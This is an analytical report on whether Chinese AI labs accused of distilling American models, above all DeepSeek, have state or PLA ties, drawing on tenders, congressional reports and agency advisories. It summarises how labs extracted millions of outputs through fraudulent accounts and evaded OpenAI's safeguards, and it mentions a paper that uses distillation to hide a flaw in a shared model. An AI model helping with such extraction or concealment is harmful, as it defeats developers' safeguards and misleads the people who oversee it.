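Most of the money described here arrived after the earliest reported campaigns to copy American models, which date from late 2024. The national AI fund was set up on 17 January 2025, according to Fundable's *国家人工智能产业投资基金*. Cheng reported Moonshot's new state shareholders in May 2026. DeepSeek had no outside shareholders until June, so its state investors cannot have used their shares to order anything it did in 2024 or 2025. StepFun received state money earlier, from Shanghai State-owned Capital Investment and its funds, in a round announced in December 2024.

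The timing is less clear for Zhipu, founded in 2019, and for Moonshot, because WireScreen's figures cover a single day and do not show when each government body acquired its interest. Officials may also have had close relations with a lab long before any state fund bought shares. The investments may even have resulted partly from the copying, since state funds prefer labs that have already produced strong models, and a lab may have produced one partly by distilling an American model. If someone steals a model in 2027, the order of events will no longer help to rule out state shareholders, because they will already have invested.

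In September 2026, US agencies accused all five start-ups of copying American models. WireScreen lists no government stake in one of them, MiniMax, while the state held 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company. So the accusations did not vary with the size of the state's stake, but five companies are too few to prove much. A proper test would need labs that American investigators examined and cleared, and no agency has published a list of such labs.

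## What Chinese military papers and purchases show

Share registers show who invested in a lab, but not whether the PLA uses its models. Evidence of military use comes from the procurement notices that PLA units post on a public website, and from the papers and patents of PLA universities and research institutes. Reuters and two Washington research centres have reviewed large numbers of these documents and found many military users of Chinese commercial models and a few of American ones. They learned much less about how those users obtained the models.

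### DeepSeek in the PLA's tenders

In October 2025 Reuters published a review of hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records, which The Jerusalem Post carried. It described the P60, a military vehicle that the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled that February. The P60 uses a DeepSeek model and can carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. Reuters also saw a dozen tenders from PLA bodies in 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek models. Only one referred to Alibaba's Qwen.

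Most of these documents contain plans or claims. Reuters could not establish whether all the products existed, or whether anyone had filled a November 2024 tender for robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University wrote that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work that would take a team of planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and the matching 48s make the figures seem more likely to have been chosen for effect than measured.

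The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, also released a study that week. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months that explicitly asked for tools built on DeepSeek's models. That is a small number for a website that posts about 25,000 notices a day, but Cheung and Lau considered the concentration on one developer significant.

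Chinese military papers on DeepSeek are uneven in quality. According to one summary, experts at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy considered DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small autonomous platforms and the "more compact" V3 better suited. But the two models are the same size, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology said DeepSeek used about 40% less energy in training than systems like GPT-4. Another Chinese article described DeepSeek as an eighth the size of GPT-4. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size or training energy, so these comparisons can only be guesses.

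In April 2026, CSET researchers McFaul and Bresnick reported in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that PLA units had also requested models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and the speech-recognition company iFlytek. One unit wanted a DeepSeek model to help command groups of unmanned vehicles, and another wanted one for propaganda and "psychological attack". In March 2025, a unit in Anhui province requested a cyber range, a closed network for practising attack and defence. The range had to work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

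The House committees quoted the same two phrases from a notice dated 10 July, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The two notices may well concern one project, so adding up the findings of different studies risks counting purchases twice. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA used DeepSeek.

Procurement records also show military buyers naming other developers' models. In October 2024 a buyer requested Zhipu's GLM models for a military office network, three months before the US Commerce Department blacklisted the company. In January 2026 the PLA sought servers that could run both Qwen and DeepSeek. A request in May listed DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models, all of which had to work on an internal network without internet access.

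DeepSeek's early lead with the PLA is easier to explain by its popularity than by ties to the state. It became famous in January 2025, and military buyers installed its models as organisations all over China were doing. DeepSeek had no outside shareholders that year, whereas Alibaba was a national giant that the Pentagon would soon call a Chinese military company, so a choice based on state ties would more likely have favoured Alibaba.

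Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 PLA requests for AI from 2023 and 2024. Most had modest budgets, deadlines were often three to six months away, and none was for a major weapons system. The researchers inferred that the PLA was experimenting. Outsiders can't easily check this reading because the documents are no longer online and the researchers, who invite questions, withheld references to individual documents as too sensitive.

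### Who wins the contracts

An award notice is better evidence than a tender, because it names a supplier. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, used keyword searches and language models to assemble CSET's set of 2,857 notices. They counted 1,560 winners, examined the 338 that had won at least twice, and classified these by what each organisation said about itself. They called a company that reported no state ownership a "nontraditional vendor", roughly a private supplier.

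| Type of supplier | Organisations | Contracts | Total of published prices | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

(The number of contracts for state-owned companies is an estimate from their average price and the 21% of their notices that gave no price.)

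The private suppliers won nearly half of the contracts but only about a quarter of the money, while state-owned companies took 63%. Eleven of the fifteen most frequent winners were state companies or institutes with long-standing defence links, such as the Chinese Academy of Sciences, with 92 contracts, and the electronics group CETC, with 90. McFaul and colleagues also think that many of the private companies almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. An earlier CSET study of contracts from 2020 had already found that most of the PLA's suppliers of AI equipment were private technology companies founded after 2010.

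The private companies that McFaul and colleagues profile mostly sell finished products. iFlytek Digital, whose owners include executives of iFlytek, won 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation. PIESAT works with satellite data, and JOUAV makes drones. None of the profiled companies is among the six labs that US agencies accused of copying American models. Tsinghua University, where Zhipu began, won seven contracts, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones, but those contracts went to the university, not to Zhipu.

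The labs' absence is weak evidence that they do no military work. The notices end in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek became famous, and a batch from early 2023 is missing. The study covers only unclassified purchases. McFaul and colleagues note that a company that performs well on a public contract may later win others by invitation, which the public never sees. A direct arrangement between the PLA and a leading lab would probably be one of these invitation-only contracts.

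Cheung and Lau found that most contracts for DeepSeek-based tools went to private companies. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a company from a coal-mining region that sells servers built around Huawei's chips and has permission to work on classified projects. Its defence contracts, worth tens of millions of yuan, were all for AI hardware. The PLA's supplier here is 100 Trust, which could get the model for free, so DeepSeek need not have signed anything or received any money.

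### Weights that anyone can download

A company that sells access to a closed model can see what its customers ask and can block them. When a company publishes a model's weights, an engineer can download them, copy them to a network with no outside connection and run the model there. The developer does not know who the users are and cannot stop them. This suits an army that wants its models on isolated networks, so the PLA's use of such a model is poor evidence that the developer supplied it.

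In late 2024, reports emerged that the PLA was using a version of Llama, an American model whose weights Meta had released to the public. Meta replied that this use broke its terms, but The Diplomat wrote that Meta could never enforce them on the PLA. The PLA had Meta's model, but few people would say that Meta had supplied the Chinese military. Recorded Future (2025), an American threat-intelligence company, judged that Chinese military intelligence work very likely used models from Meta and OpenAI, alongside Chinese ones from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba.

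American and Chinese models are sometimes hard to separate. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips for modelling work with "DeepSeek-70B" and "Qwen-32B", according to McFaul and Bresnick. DeepSeek made its best-known model of that size by retraining Meta's Llama. If the laboratory meant that model, a request that looks like evidence about DeepSeek concerned a model built from Meta's weights.

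The tenders are very weak evidence that DeepSeek works with the military, because PLA units would probably have asked for a free and famous Chinese model whether or not it did. A US State Department official has claimed that DeepSeek's support goes beyond open access, but the tenders cannot confirm that. Showing direct dealings would require evidence that DeepSeek itself took part, such as a contract it signed or engineers it sent.

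The House committees reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's headquarters in Beijing several times, most recently in August. The committees understand the bureau to handle cyber espionage and the interception of communications, and had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between it and Zhipu. They did not describe the conversations, and the visitors may have wanted anything from help with a downloaded model to a joint project. But Zhipu had to receive the visitors, so the visits are stronger evidence about the company than the 2024 request for GLM on an office network.

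### Military researchers who went to American models themselves

The second Reuters review, from July 2026, looked at distillation in more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Military Times carried it as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026). Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation had analysed over 60 of the papers. Reuters verified the literature and found about two dozen more military-linked cases.

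The clearest case comes from PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing. Its researchers wanted a model that could summarise software code, but they considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. So they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of code and trained a Chinese model on them, so that the new model could run entirely inside military networks. They reported no significant difference between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision. Reuters describes the unit as one for military intelligence and cyber warfare. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles, because unit numbers beginning with 96 belong to that force.

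Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate artificial examples for training a small model that sorts texts into categories. They proposed using it to monitor social media and moderate content. Researchers at Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police asked InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, for eight answers to each question and corrected the weaker ones by hand before training a model on the answers.

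Not all of the eighty documents about distillation describe copying an American model. The full Reuters text, carried by NDTV, includes examples that look like ordinary engineering. The National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model to fit on a drone, and the Academy of Military Sciences did much the same with a target-recognition model for use at sea. Reuters names no American model in either case. Cheung also writes that most of the policing and surveillance research seems to distil Chinese models.

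Some of Cheung's evidence that Chinese researchers hide their copying is about something else. One example is a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China on "federated learning", in which many parties train a shared model without pooling their data. The paper uses distillation to make a hidden flaw in the shared model harder to detect, which is a method of sabotage rather than secret copying. Some of the study's footnotes also seem to be swapped. The footnote for the Claude case cites a paper about attacks on models that read images in command systems.

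Cheung argues that the most valuable thing to obtain is frontier reasoning, the intermediate steps by which the best models work through a hard problem. The American models in these three cases are poor examples of it. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and Haiku was the smallest of its family, and summarising code and sorting social media posts require little reasoning. Cheung explains that Chinese journals publish one to two years after the work, so the papers describe experiments on the models of 2023 and 2024 and show only a minimum of what researchers can do now. That is fair, but the researchers' present abilities still have to be inferred.

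No Chinese AI company collected the American models' outputs for Unit 96941 or the North University. Anthropic says it does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, yet the university's researchers used it. A military institute can therefore sometimes get what it wants from an American model without DeepSeek or Moonshot, so finding an American model's abilities in a PLA system would not by itself implicate either company.

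The military papers describe small models for narrow tasks. Commercial labs have run copying campaigns of millions of exchanges, and they have the staff and computing power to build a general-purpose model from the results. A lab is still the more plausible collector for copying on that scale.

Stolen weights would need less skill to use, because a thief need only load them onto enough chips. At one byte per parameter, a model with three trillion parameters, the reported size of Zhipu's delayed flagship, takes up about 3,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model would fill 38 of them. That is more than twice what the PLA laboratory asked for in May 2025, but an army could afford it. State hackers who stole weights could give them straight to a military institute, without any commercial lab holding a copy.

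### When a lab publishes what it copied

Both points so far weaken the link between commercial labs and the military. Open release strengthens it in one respect, because a lab that distils an American model and publishes the result passes American abilities to the PLA without dealing with it. McFaul and Bresnick argue more generally that whatever helps the labs also helps the PLA, because, as far as they know, commercial labs rather than the government develop China's most capable models.

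It is hard to say how much copied ability spreads this way. Cheung recounts that a team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences used trick questions to test the origins of Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 answered that OpenAI had created it. These answers suggest that the training text included outputs from American models, but they do not prove a deliberate campaign to copy them, since people have posted many conversations with American chatbots on the web.

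Tracing the models afterwards is harder still. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the commission that advises Congress on China, counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee point out that users can adapt and rename a downloaded model and put it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committees were worried about American businesses, but the same applies to Chinese military software. A PLA system could contain Qwen under another name, and a search of the tenders for "Qwen" would miss it. The single Qwen tender that Reuters saw in 2025 may therefore understate the military's use of Alibaba's models.

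A lab with stolen weights would have good reason not to publish them, because the American owner could download the file, compare it with its own and prove the theft. The lab would more likely keep the model on its own servers and sell access, as the Beijing lab does in the imagined theft. The PLA would then need an account or a copy, so a contract with the lab or a visit to its offices would be much more informative than a tender for a free model. But the lab could also privately use the stolen model to teach a new model, then publish the new one. Its weights would be different, so the owner could not prove the theft just by comparing files. The PLA could download the new model on the day of release and get many of the stolen model's abilities.

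## The dispute over DeepSeek's support for the military

A PLA tender for a DeepSeek model shows that a unit wanted the model, but not whether DeepSeek itself works with the PLA. A senior State Department official has said that it does, in an account that Reuters published on 23 June 2025 and NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls* carried in full. The official, who spoke anonymously to discuss government information, said Washington understood that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official said this support went "above and beyond open-source access" to DeepSeek's models, so the claim covers more than soldiers downloading them.

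The official gave only one concrete example of such support, which was that DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. Reuters did not report which institutions, or any date or contract. The official also said that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the PLA and organisations affiliated with the defence industry. Reuters could not verify the records. The number is plausible, given the dozens of such documents that Jamestown's researchers later found. But a mention does not necessarily record a purchase from DeepSeek, and one notice may contain several mentions.

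The claim about services matters more, and it is specific enough to check. An award notice naming DeepSeek as the supplier would confirm it, as would a PLA institute's paper crediting the company's engineers. No such document is publicly known. The official also gave no level of confidence, whereas the House committees' account of PLA visitors to Zhipu included the unit, the month of the latest visit and the level of confidence. The official may have withheld such details to protect a source, but without them readers cannot tell how well documented the finding is.

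An interagency committee also approved DeepSeek for blacklisting in 2025, so other departments presumably found some evidence against it persuasive. But the State Department sits on that committee, and its officials may have relied on the same intelligence in both places, so the approval may not be an independent finding.

### What the House committee claimed

Two months before the interview, the House Select Committee on the CCP (the Chinese Communist Party) had published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report on the company. Its investigators concluded that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China, alters answers to suit Party propaganda, very probably copied American models, and appears to rely on restricted American chips. They did not claim that DeepSeek provided services to the PLA.

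The military links in the report are more distant. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, studied under Xiang Zhiyu, whose research includes drone swarms and battlefield systems. According to the encyclopedia article *Liang Wenfeng*, Liang's 2010 thesis was about tracking objects with a low-cost camera. Object tracking has civilian as well as military uses, and Liang went on to build a hedge fund. The committee also noted that DeepSeek operates in a state-subsidised innovation corridor in Hangzhou and has ties to Zhejiang Lab, a research institute that the science ministry considers strategic. Many other companies in Hangzhou could have similar links.

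Some of these claims became stronger as people repeated them. The committee had described the corridor as state-subsidised, but Huot-Marchand (2025), in *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*, applied the word to DeepSeek itself. Nine days after the report came out, the committee's staff wrote in a newsletter, *The Select* (2025), that DeepSeek's tools had helped Chinese military research institutes generate code. This is not among the report's findings, though it may be true, since anyone can download the tools.

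### User data

The State Department official said that DeepSeek was sharing user information and statistics with Beijing's surveillance apparatus, but Reuters reported no evidence for this. The House committee had better evidence for the narrower claim that DeepSeek sends users' data to China, which the company's own privacy policy acknowledges. Feroot, a security company, had also found code in DeepSeek's login page that linked it to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

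Tau (2025), a reporter for the Associated Press, asked two academic security experts to check Feroot's work, and both confirmed the link. One, Joel Reardon of the University of Calgary, saw no data transferred in his tests but concluded that the link was probably active for some users or login methods. The committee acknowledged in its report that the extent of the transmission "remains unconfirmed". It was less careful in its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), which said that DeepSeek "covertly funnels American user data" to the Party.

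In an order dated 24 July 2026, which became public in October, the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that officials described DeepSeek as privately owned and pointed out that its servers are in China, where the law gives the government extensive access to private companies' infrastructure. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* reports that Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, wrote that typing questions into the models "may result in the transfer of sensitive data".

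The State Department official said that DeepSeek was already sharing data with the security apparatus. A year later, in a signed order, Mullin relied instead on what Chinese law would allow. This does not refute the official, because Mullin could exclude a supplier without proving a transfer of data. He also did not need to cite military support, so its absence from the reported grounds is only slight evidence against the allegation.

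Proof that DeepSeek hands over user data would be only indirect evidence about whether it would share a stolen model. It would show that the company actually cooperates with the security services, not just that the law requires it to. The security services might still have no interest in its models, or might already have them.

### Chips and copied models

The official also accused DeepSeek of getting around American export controls, saying it had "large volumes" of Nvidia's banned H100 chips and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia. The official would not say whether the attempt had succeeded. The official said DeepSeek was also seeking remote access to American chips in the region's data centres, which was legal at the time for a company that was not blacklisted.

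Estimates of how many H100s DeepSeek has vary widely. The head of a rival start-up had put the number at 50,000. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that DeepSeek had bought some after the ban, but far fewer than that. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis, which the House committee cited, estimated 10,000 H100s among at least 60,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia said its review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, a version made for the Chinese market, not H100s. Nvidia and the three sources could both be right, since smuggled chips would be unlikely to appear in Nvidia's records under DeepSeek's name. Moolenaar (2025), the committee's chairman, cited a December 2025 Bloomberg item about another report, by The Information, that DeepSeek was using banned chips.

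Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025, and local media linked the case to the movement of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. The House committee described the charges as if they concerned illegal exports to DeepSeek. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Singapore's trade ministry had earlier repeated Nvidia's assurance that it had no reason to believe its shipments to Singapore had ended up at DeepSeek.

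The evidence that DeepSeek copied American models is more detailed. OpenAI wrote to the committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, which a developer can use for distillation. It also wrote that they had used its models to grade answers and filter training data. The committee added that DeepSeek staff had used aliases and bought dozens of accounts through international banking channels. DeepSeek has said it trained its V3 model on naturally occurring data from the web and did not intentionally use synthetic data from OpenAI, according to Newsmax's *State Dept Warns of Alleged AI Thefts by DeepSeek, Other China Firms* (2026). That statement is about V3, but OpenAI drew attention in its letter to the later R1.

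If these accusations are right, DeepSeek is willing to break American rules to get technology. But they don't address what it then gives to the army, and a purely commercial lab would have the same reasons to want chips and training data.

### A private lab and its new friends

WireScreen concluded from company filings that DeepSeek was built, officially, "with private and not state capital". The House committee put the initial funding from Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, at $420 million.

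National leaders seem to have taken an interest in Liang fairly late. On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, he attended a meeting at which Premier Li Qiang collected comments on the government's annual work report. The company was then more than a year old and had recently published V3. R1 made it famous abroad about a week later, so officials had noticed DeepSeek before most foreigners did, though not clearly before it had built a strong model. On 17 February President Xi received Liang in Beijing along with other business leaders, including the founders of Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei.

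These meetings show that Liang had access to the leadership and that the leadership wanted people to know it, but not that he agreed to work for the PLA. Li's meeting also included people from education, culture and sport, and Xi's guests ran companies in industries ranging from cars to animal feed, so an invitation to either is poor evidence that someone supplies the military.

In March 2025 The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports and could no longer travel abroad freely. These limits are a closer tie than a photograph with the president because they affect the people who know how the models work, and they suggest that somebody considered that knowledge too valuable to lose. But the employer may have imposed them to stop rivals from poaching staff or learning its methods. Even if officials asked for them, the purpose would be to keep knowledge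 in China, which the government could do without sharing it with the army.

Any pressure that began in 2025 cannot explain how DeepSeek trained V3 or R1, but it could help explain support for the military that began afterwards. The official told Reuters in June 2025 that such support was likely to continue, and did not say when it started.

### The Nvidia records

Moolenaar wrote about DeepSeek again on 28 January 2026, in a letter to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. His committee had obtained records from Nvidia and used them to show that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek train more efficiently (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). By Nvidia's figures, training V3 took only 2.788 million H800 chip-hours. The records concern work in 2024, according to The Hans India's *Nvidia's Support to DeepSeek Raises U.S. Concerns*.

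Moolenaar conceded that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as an ordinary commercial partner, and that at the time "nothing in the public record flagged it as a military contractor". He wrote that DeepSeek's true nature became clear only later. His evidence for this was a Jamestown study of procurement documents and a Foundation for Defense of Democracies brief on the use of DeepSeek's models by military hospitals and mobilisation planners. None of it came from the Nvidia records. He did not mention the State Department official's claim about services to research institutions.

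Moolenaar nevertheless asked the Commerce Department to prevent the kind of access that the PLA had "gained from DeepSeek". His letter shows that the PLA uses DeepSeek's models, and it is useful evidence about Nvidia. It adds almost nothing to the public tenders as evidence on whether DeepSeek itself supplied the PLA.

### Denials and silence

The Chinese Defence Ministry replied to the Reuters story within days. Its spokesman, Zhang Xiaogang, objected to "any slander and smear against the Chinese side" (Jiang, 2025, *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use*). He could have said this whether or not the accusation was true. When Reuters revealed the stalled blacklisting in June 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian accused Washington of abusing export controls to suppress Chinese companies (NDTV Profit, *DeepSeek Spared For Now*). Mao Ning, another Foreign Ministry spokesperson,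 responded to the Homeland Security ban by promising to protect Chinese companies' "legitimate rights and interests" (ABC News, 2026, *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*).

DeepSeek has said nothing in public about the alleged military services. It did not answer Reuters' questions in June 2025 about privacy and chips, and it did not immediately comment on the Nvidia letter, the State Department's cable about distillation or the federal ban. Its silence about the military allegations reveals little, because it ignores nearly every question from foreign reporters. A denial would not settle much either, because Chinese law requires anyone who assists intelligence work to keep it secret.

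The closest thing to a company position on military use is DeepSeek's model licence. ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces version 1.0, which makes a list of prohibited uses binding, and ConductAtlas quotes one of them as "For military use in any way". The ban is consistent with DeepSeek being a civilian lab, but Meta's terms did not stop the PLA from using Llama, and DeepSeek's licence restricts other people, so the company could give the PLA separate permission at any time. DeepSeek also released R1 under the MIT licence, a common open-source licence that has no such ban.

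Nvidia responded to Moolenaar that China has "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications" and that it would make no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology. That is an argument about whether the PLA needs Nvidia, not about whether DeepSeek works for the PLA. The PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025 also evidently saw value in American technology.

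### Three meanings of "support"

"Support" could mean several things. DeepSeek might sell the PLA access to its models or help with installing them, tailor a model to a military task, or pass on technology it had acquired from others, including capabilities copied from American models.

Selling a service fits the official's words best, since the official spoke of technology services to research institutions. It is also the least unusual possibility. American labs sell to the Pentagon, and an engineer who spends a week setting up a published model for a military institute gives it little it couldn't get elsewhere. But if DeepSeek held stolen weights, the same arrangement would let the institute use an unpublished model, though without holding a copy.

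There is less evidence that DeepSeek has tailored its models for the military. In a 2025 letter, which the committee announced as *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*, Moolenaar wrote that a version of R1 that DeepSeek "has fine-tuned for the PLA" (trained further for its use) was now "a feasible option" for China's military. The sentence leaves unclear whether this version exists or is only possible, and offers no evidence of either. His 2026 letter cited tests by the security company CrowdStrike, in which R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt touched on topics that the Party probably considers sensitive. CrowdStrike could not establish why. Even if this was deliberate, it would show that the model was shaped for political ends, not adapted for military use.

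If the model had been stolen, tailoring it for the PLA would matter more than providing an ordinary service. PLA units often want models on networks with no outside connection, so DeepSeek could not provide the model entirely from its own servers. It would probably have to deliver a copy of the adapted weights, which would make the PLA a recipient of the stolen model whether or not anyone at the institute knew where it came from.

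Passing on acquired technology is the only one of the three that bears directly on who receives stolen models, and nobody quoted here has accused DeepSeek of it. The official said DeepSeek supported the military, and OpenAI said DeepSeek copied its models. A reader could conclude from these two claims that the PLA received OpenAI's abilities from DeepSeek, and it probably did to some extent, through the models DeepSeek publishes. To show more, an investigator would need evidence that DeepSeek gave the PLA something it did not publish, such as an unreleased model or the data it had collected from OpenAI.

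## What US agencies say about Beijing's role in copying American models

Even if DeepSeek has worked for the PLA, that would not show that Beijing told it to copy American models. The best public evidence on Beijing's role comes from documents that two American AI companies, the White House and three US agencies published in 2026. These contain fairly detailed accusations against Chinese companies but little about the Chinese government. Their strongest finding about the government is that it probably knew about the copying.

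### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported

OpenAI wrote to the House Select Committee on the CCP on 12 February, according to Mahmood's testimony. OpenAI warned that DeepSeek was trying to replicate the performance of its models and those of other leading American labs (Eadicicco, 2026, *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign*).

Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The table lists Anthropic's exchange count for each lab alongside the government stake that WireScreen traced in August 2026.

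| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Share of the three labs' total | Government stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | about 1% | 0.28% |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | about 21% | 18.1% |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | about 79% | no figure |

DeepSeek, whose models appear most often in the PLA's tenders, accounts for about 1% of the copying that Anthropic counted. MiniMax, about which there is much less military evidence, accounts for nearly four-fifths. The comparison is limited because Anthropic could count only the traffic to its own models, and DeepSeek may have preferred OpenAI's. Still, ranking the three labs by their known military ties gives a different order from ranking them by the copying Anthropic counted.

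Anthropic's evidence is mostly about who did the copying. The company traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, matched data attached to Moonshot's requests with the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with its published product plans. Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions and that other companies had confirmed some of them. If that is right, the labs' own employees did the copying and the labs kept the results.

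The campaigns also look like commercial work. All three concentrated on commercially valuable abilities such as reasoning and coding. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours, much as a product team chasing a competitor would. A lab under government instructions might have done the same, so this is only mild evidence against state direction.

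DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe" answers to questions about dissidents and Party leaders. Anthropic thought the answers were probably meant to teach DeepSeek's own models to steer away from such subjects. Chinese chatbots have to satisfy the censors, so government policy shaped what DeepSeek wanted from Claude, but that doesn't mean an official told the company to get it from Claude.

OpenAI and Anthropic both compete with the companies they accused. Anthropic also used its findings to argue for export controls on chips, which it had long supported. It wrote that distillation helps foreign labs, "including those subject to the control of the Chinese Communist Party", but did not identify those labs or explain how the Party controls them. None of this makes Anthropic's account false, and a company would take a considerable risk by inventing links to named labs' employees. But outsiders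 cannot inspect Anthropic's logs. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* said after the April memo that the debate had so far relied on disclosures by the targeted labs. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers also reported seeing people they linked to DeepSeek take large volumes of data from OpenAI's service in 2024, but Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI.

### The White House memo of April 2026

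The government itself made the accusation on 23 April, in a memo by Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office. ANI's *US flags industrial-scale AI model distillation by Chinese firms* reproduces the memo's main passages. Kratsios wrote that the government had information that "foreign entities, principally based in China" were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He promised to share information with American companies, help them coordinate, develop defences with them and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

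"Foreign entities, principally based in China" could mean state laboratories or start-ups, and the quoted passages do not identify who gave them instructions. Kratsios called the campaigns "coordinated", but he was describing large numbers of accounts working together, which one company can arrange.

A State Department cable told diplomats to raise concerns about "adversaries' extraction and distillation" of American models and mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *US State Department upgrades AI theft accusations*. "Adversaries" usually means governments in American official writing, but the organisations in the cable are firms. Washington also sent Beijing a formal message.

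Congress appeared to regard Beijing's role as not yet established. The day before the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the companies behind such campaigns. The executive branch would also have to document any material help those companies received from the governments of "countries of concern".

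### "Likely with Chinese government awareness"

On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued the fullest official account, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, since at least late 2024.

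The agencies mention the Chinese government's role twice. In the summary, they wrote that the six companies copied American models "Likely with Chinese government awareness". At the start of the attribution section, they wrote that the Chinese AI sector had turned to a comprehensive distillation strategy "Likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". The second statement describes an industry-wide practice, which would be easier for officials to notice than copying by six companies.

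The American intelligence agencies' writing standard defines "likely" as a probability of 55% to 80%. If the three agencies used the word that way, they left a 20% to 45% chance that Beijing did not know.

Beijing very likely knew by September, at least about the allegations. Soon after R1 came out in January 2025, David Sacks, then a White House adviser, accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models, and the accusation made news around the world. Washington's formal message followed in April 2026. The agencies' judgment is therefore most informative about late 2024, when the copying was not yet public. If Beijing knew then, it had probably learned of the copying from the companies or by watching them.

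CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* makes a stronger claim, that political leaders in Beijing "tacitly encouraged but not directed" the practice. The article presents this as a paraphrase of the agencies' view, but neither of the two official sentences about the government mentions encouragement. The official wording is much closer to the claim that leaders did not direct the practice.

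In the distillation advisory, the agencies called the six companies "China-based", but they are willing to publicly link hacking or a Chinese company to the state when they think they can. In August 2025, they and others issued IC3's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an advisory on intrusions into telecoms and government networks. In October 2026, they linked Integrity Technology Group to the Chinese government and accused it of breaching networks and supporting other hackers, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat*.

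The agencies may have stopped short of finding that Beijing ordered the copying because they had good evidence about the companies and not much about the government. They may instead have held something back, since President Trump was due to meet President Xi later in September and such a finding would have been awkward. That explanation is less simple, because diplomacy did not stop them from accusing six of China's best-known AI companies about two weeks before the meeting.

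### Errors in the agencies' account

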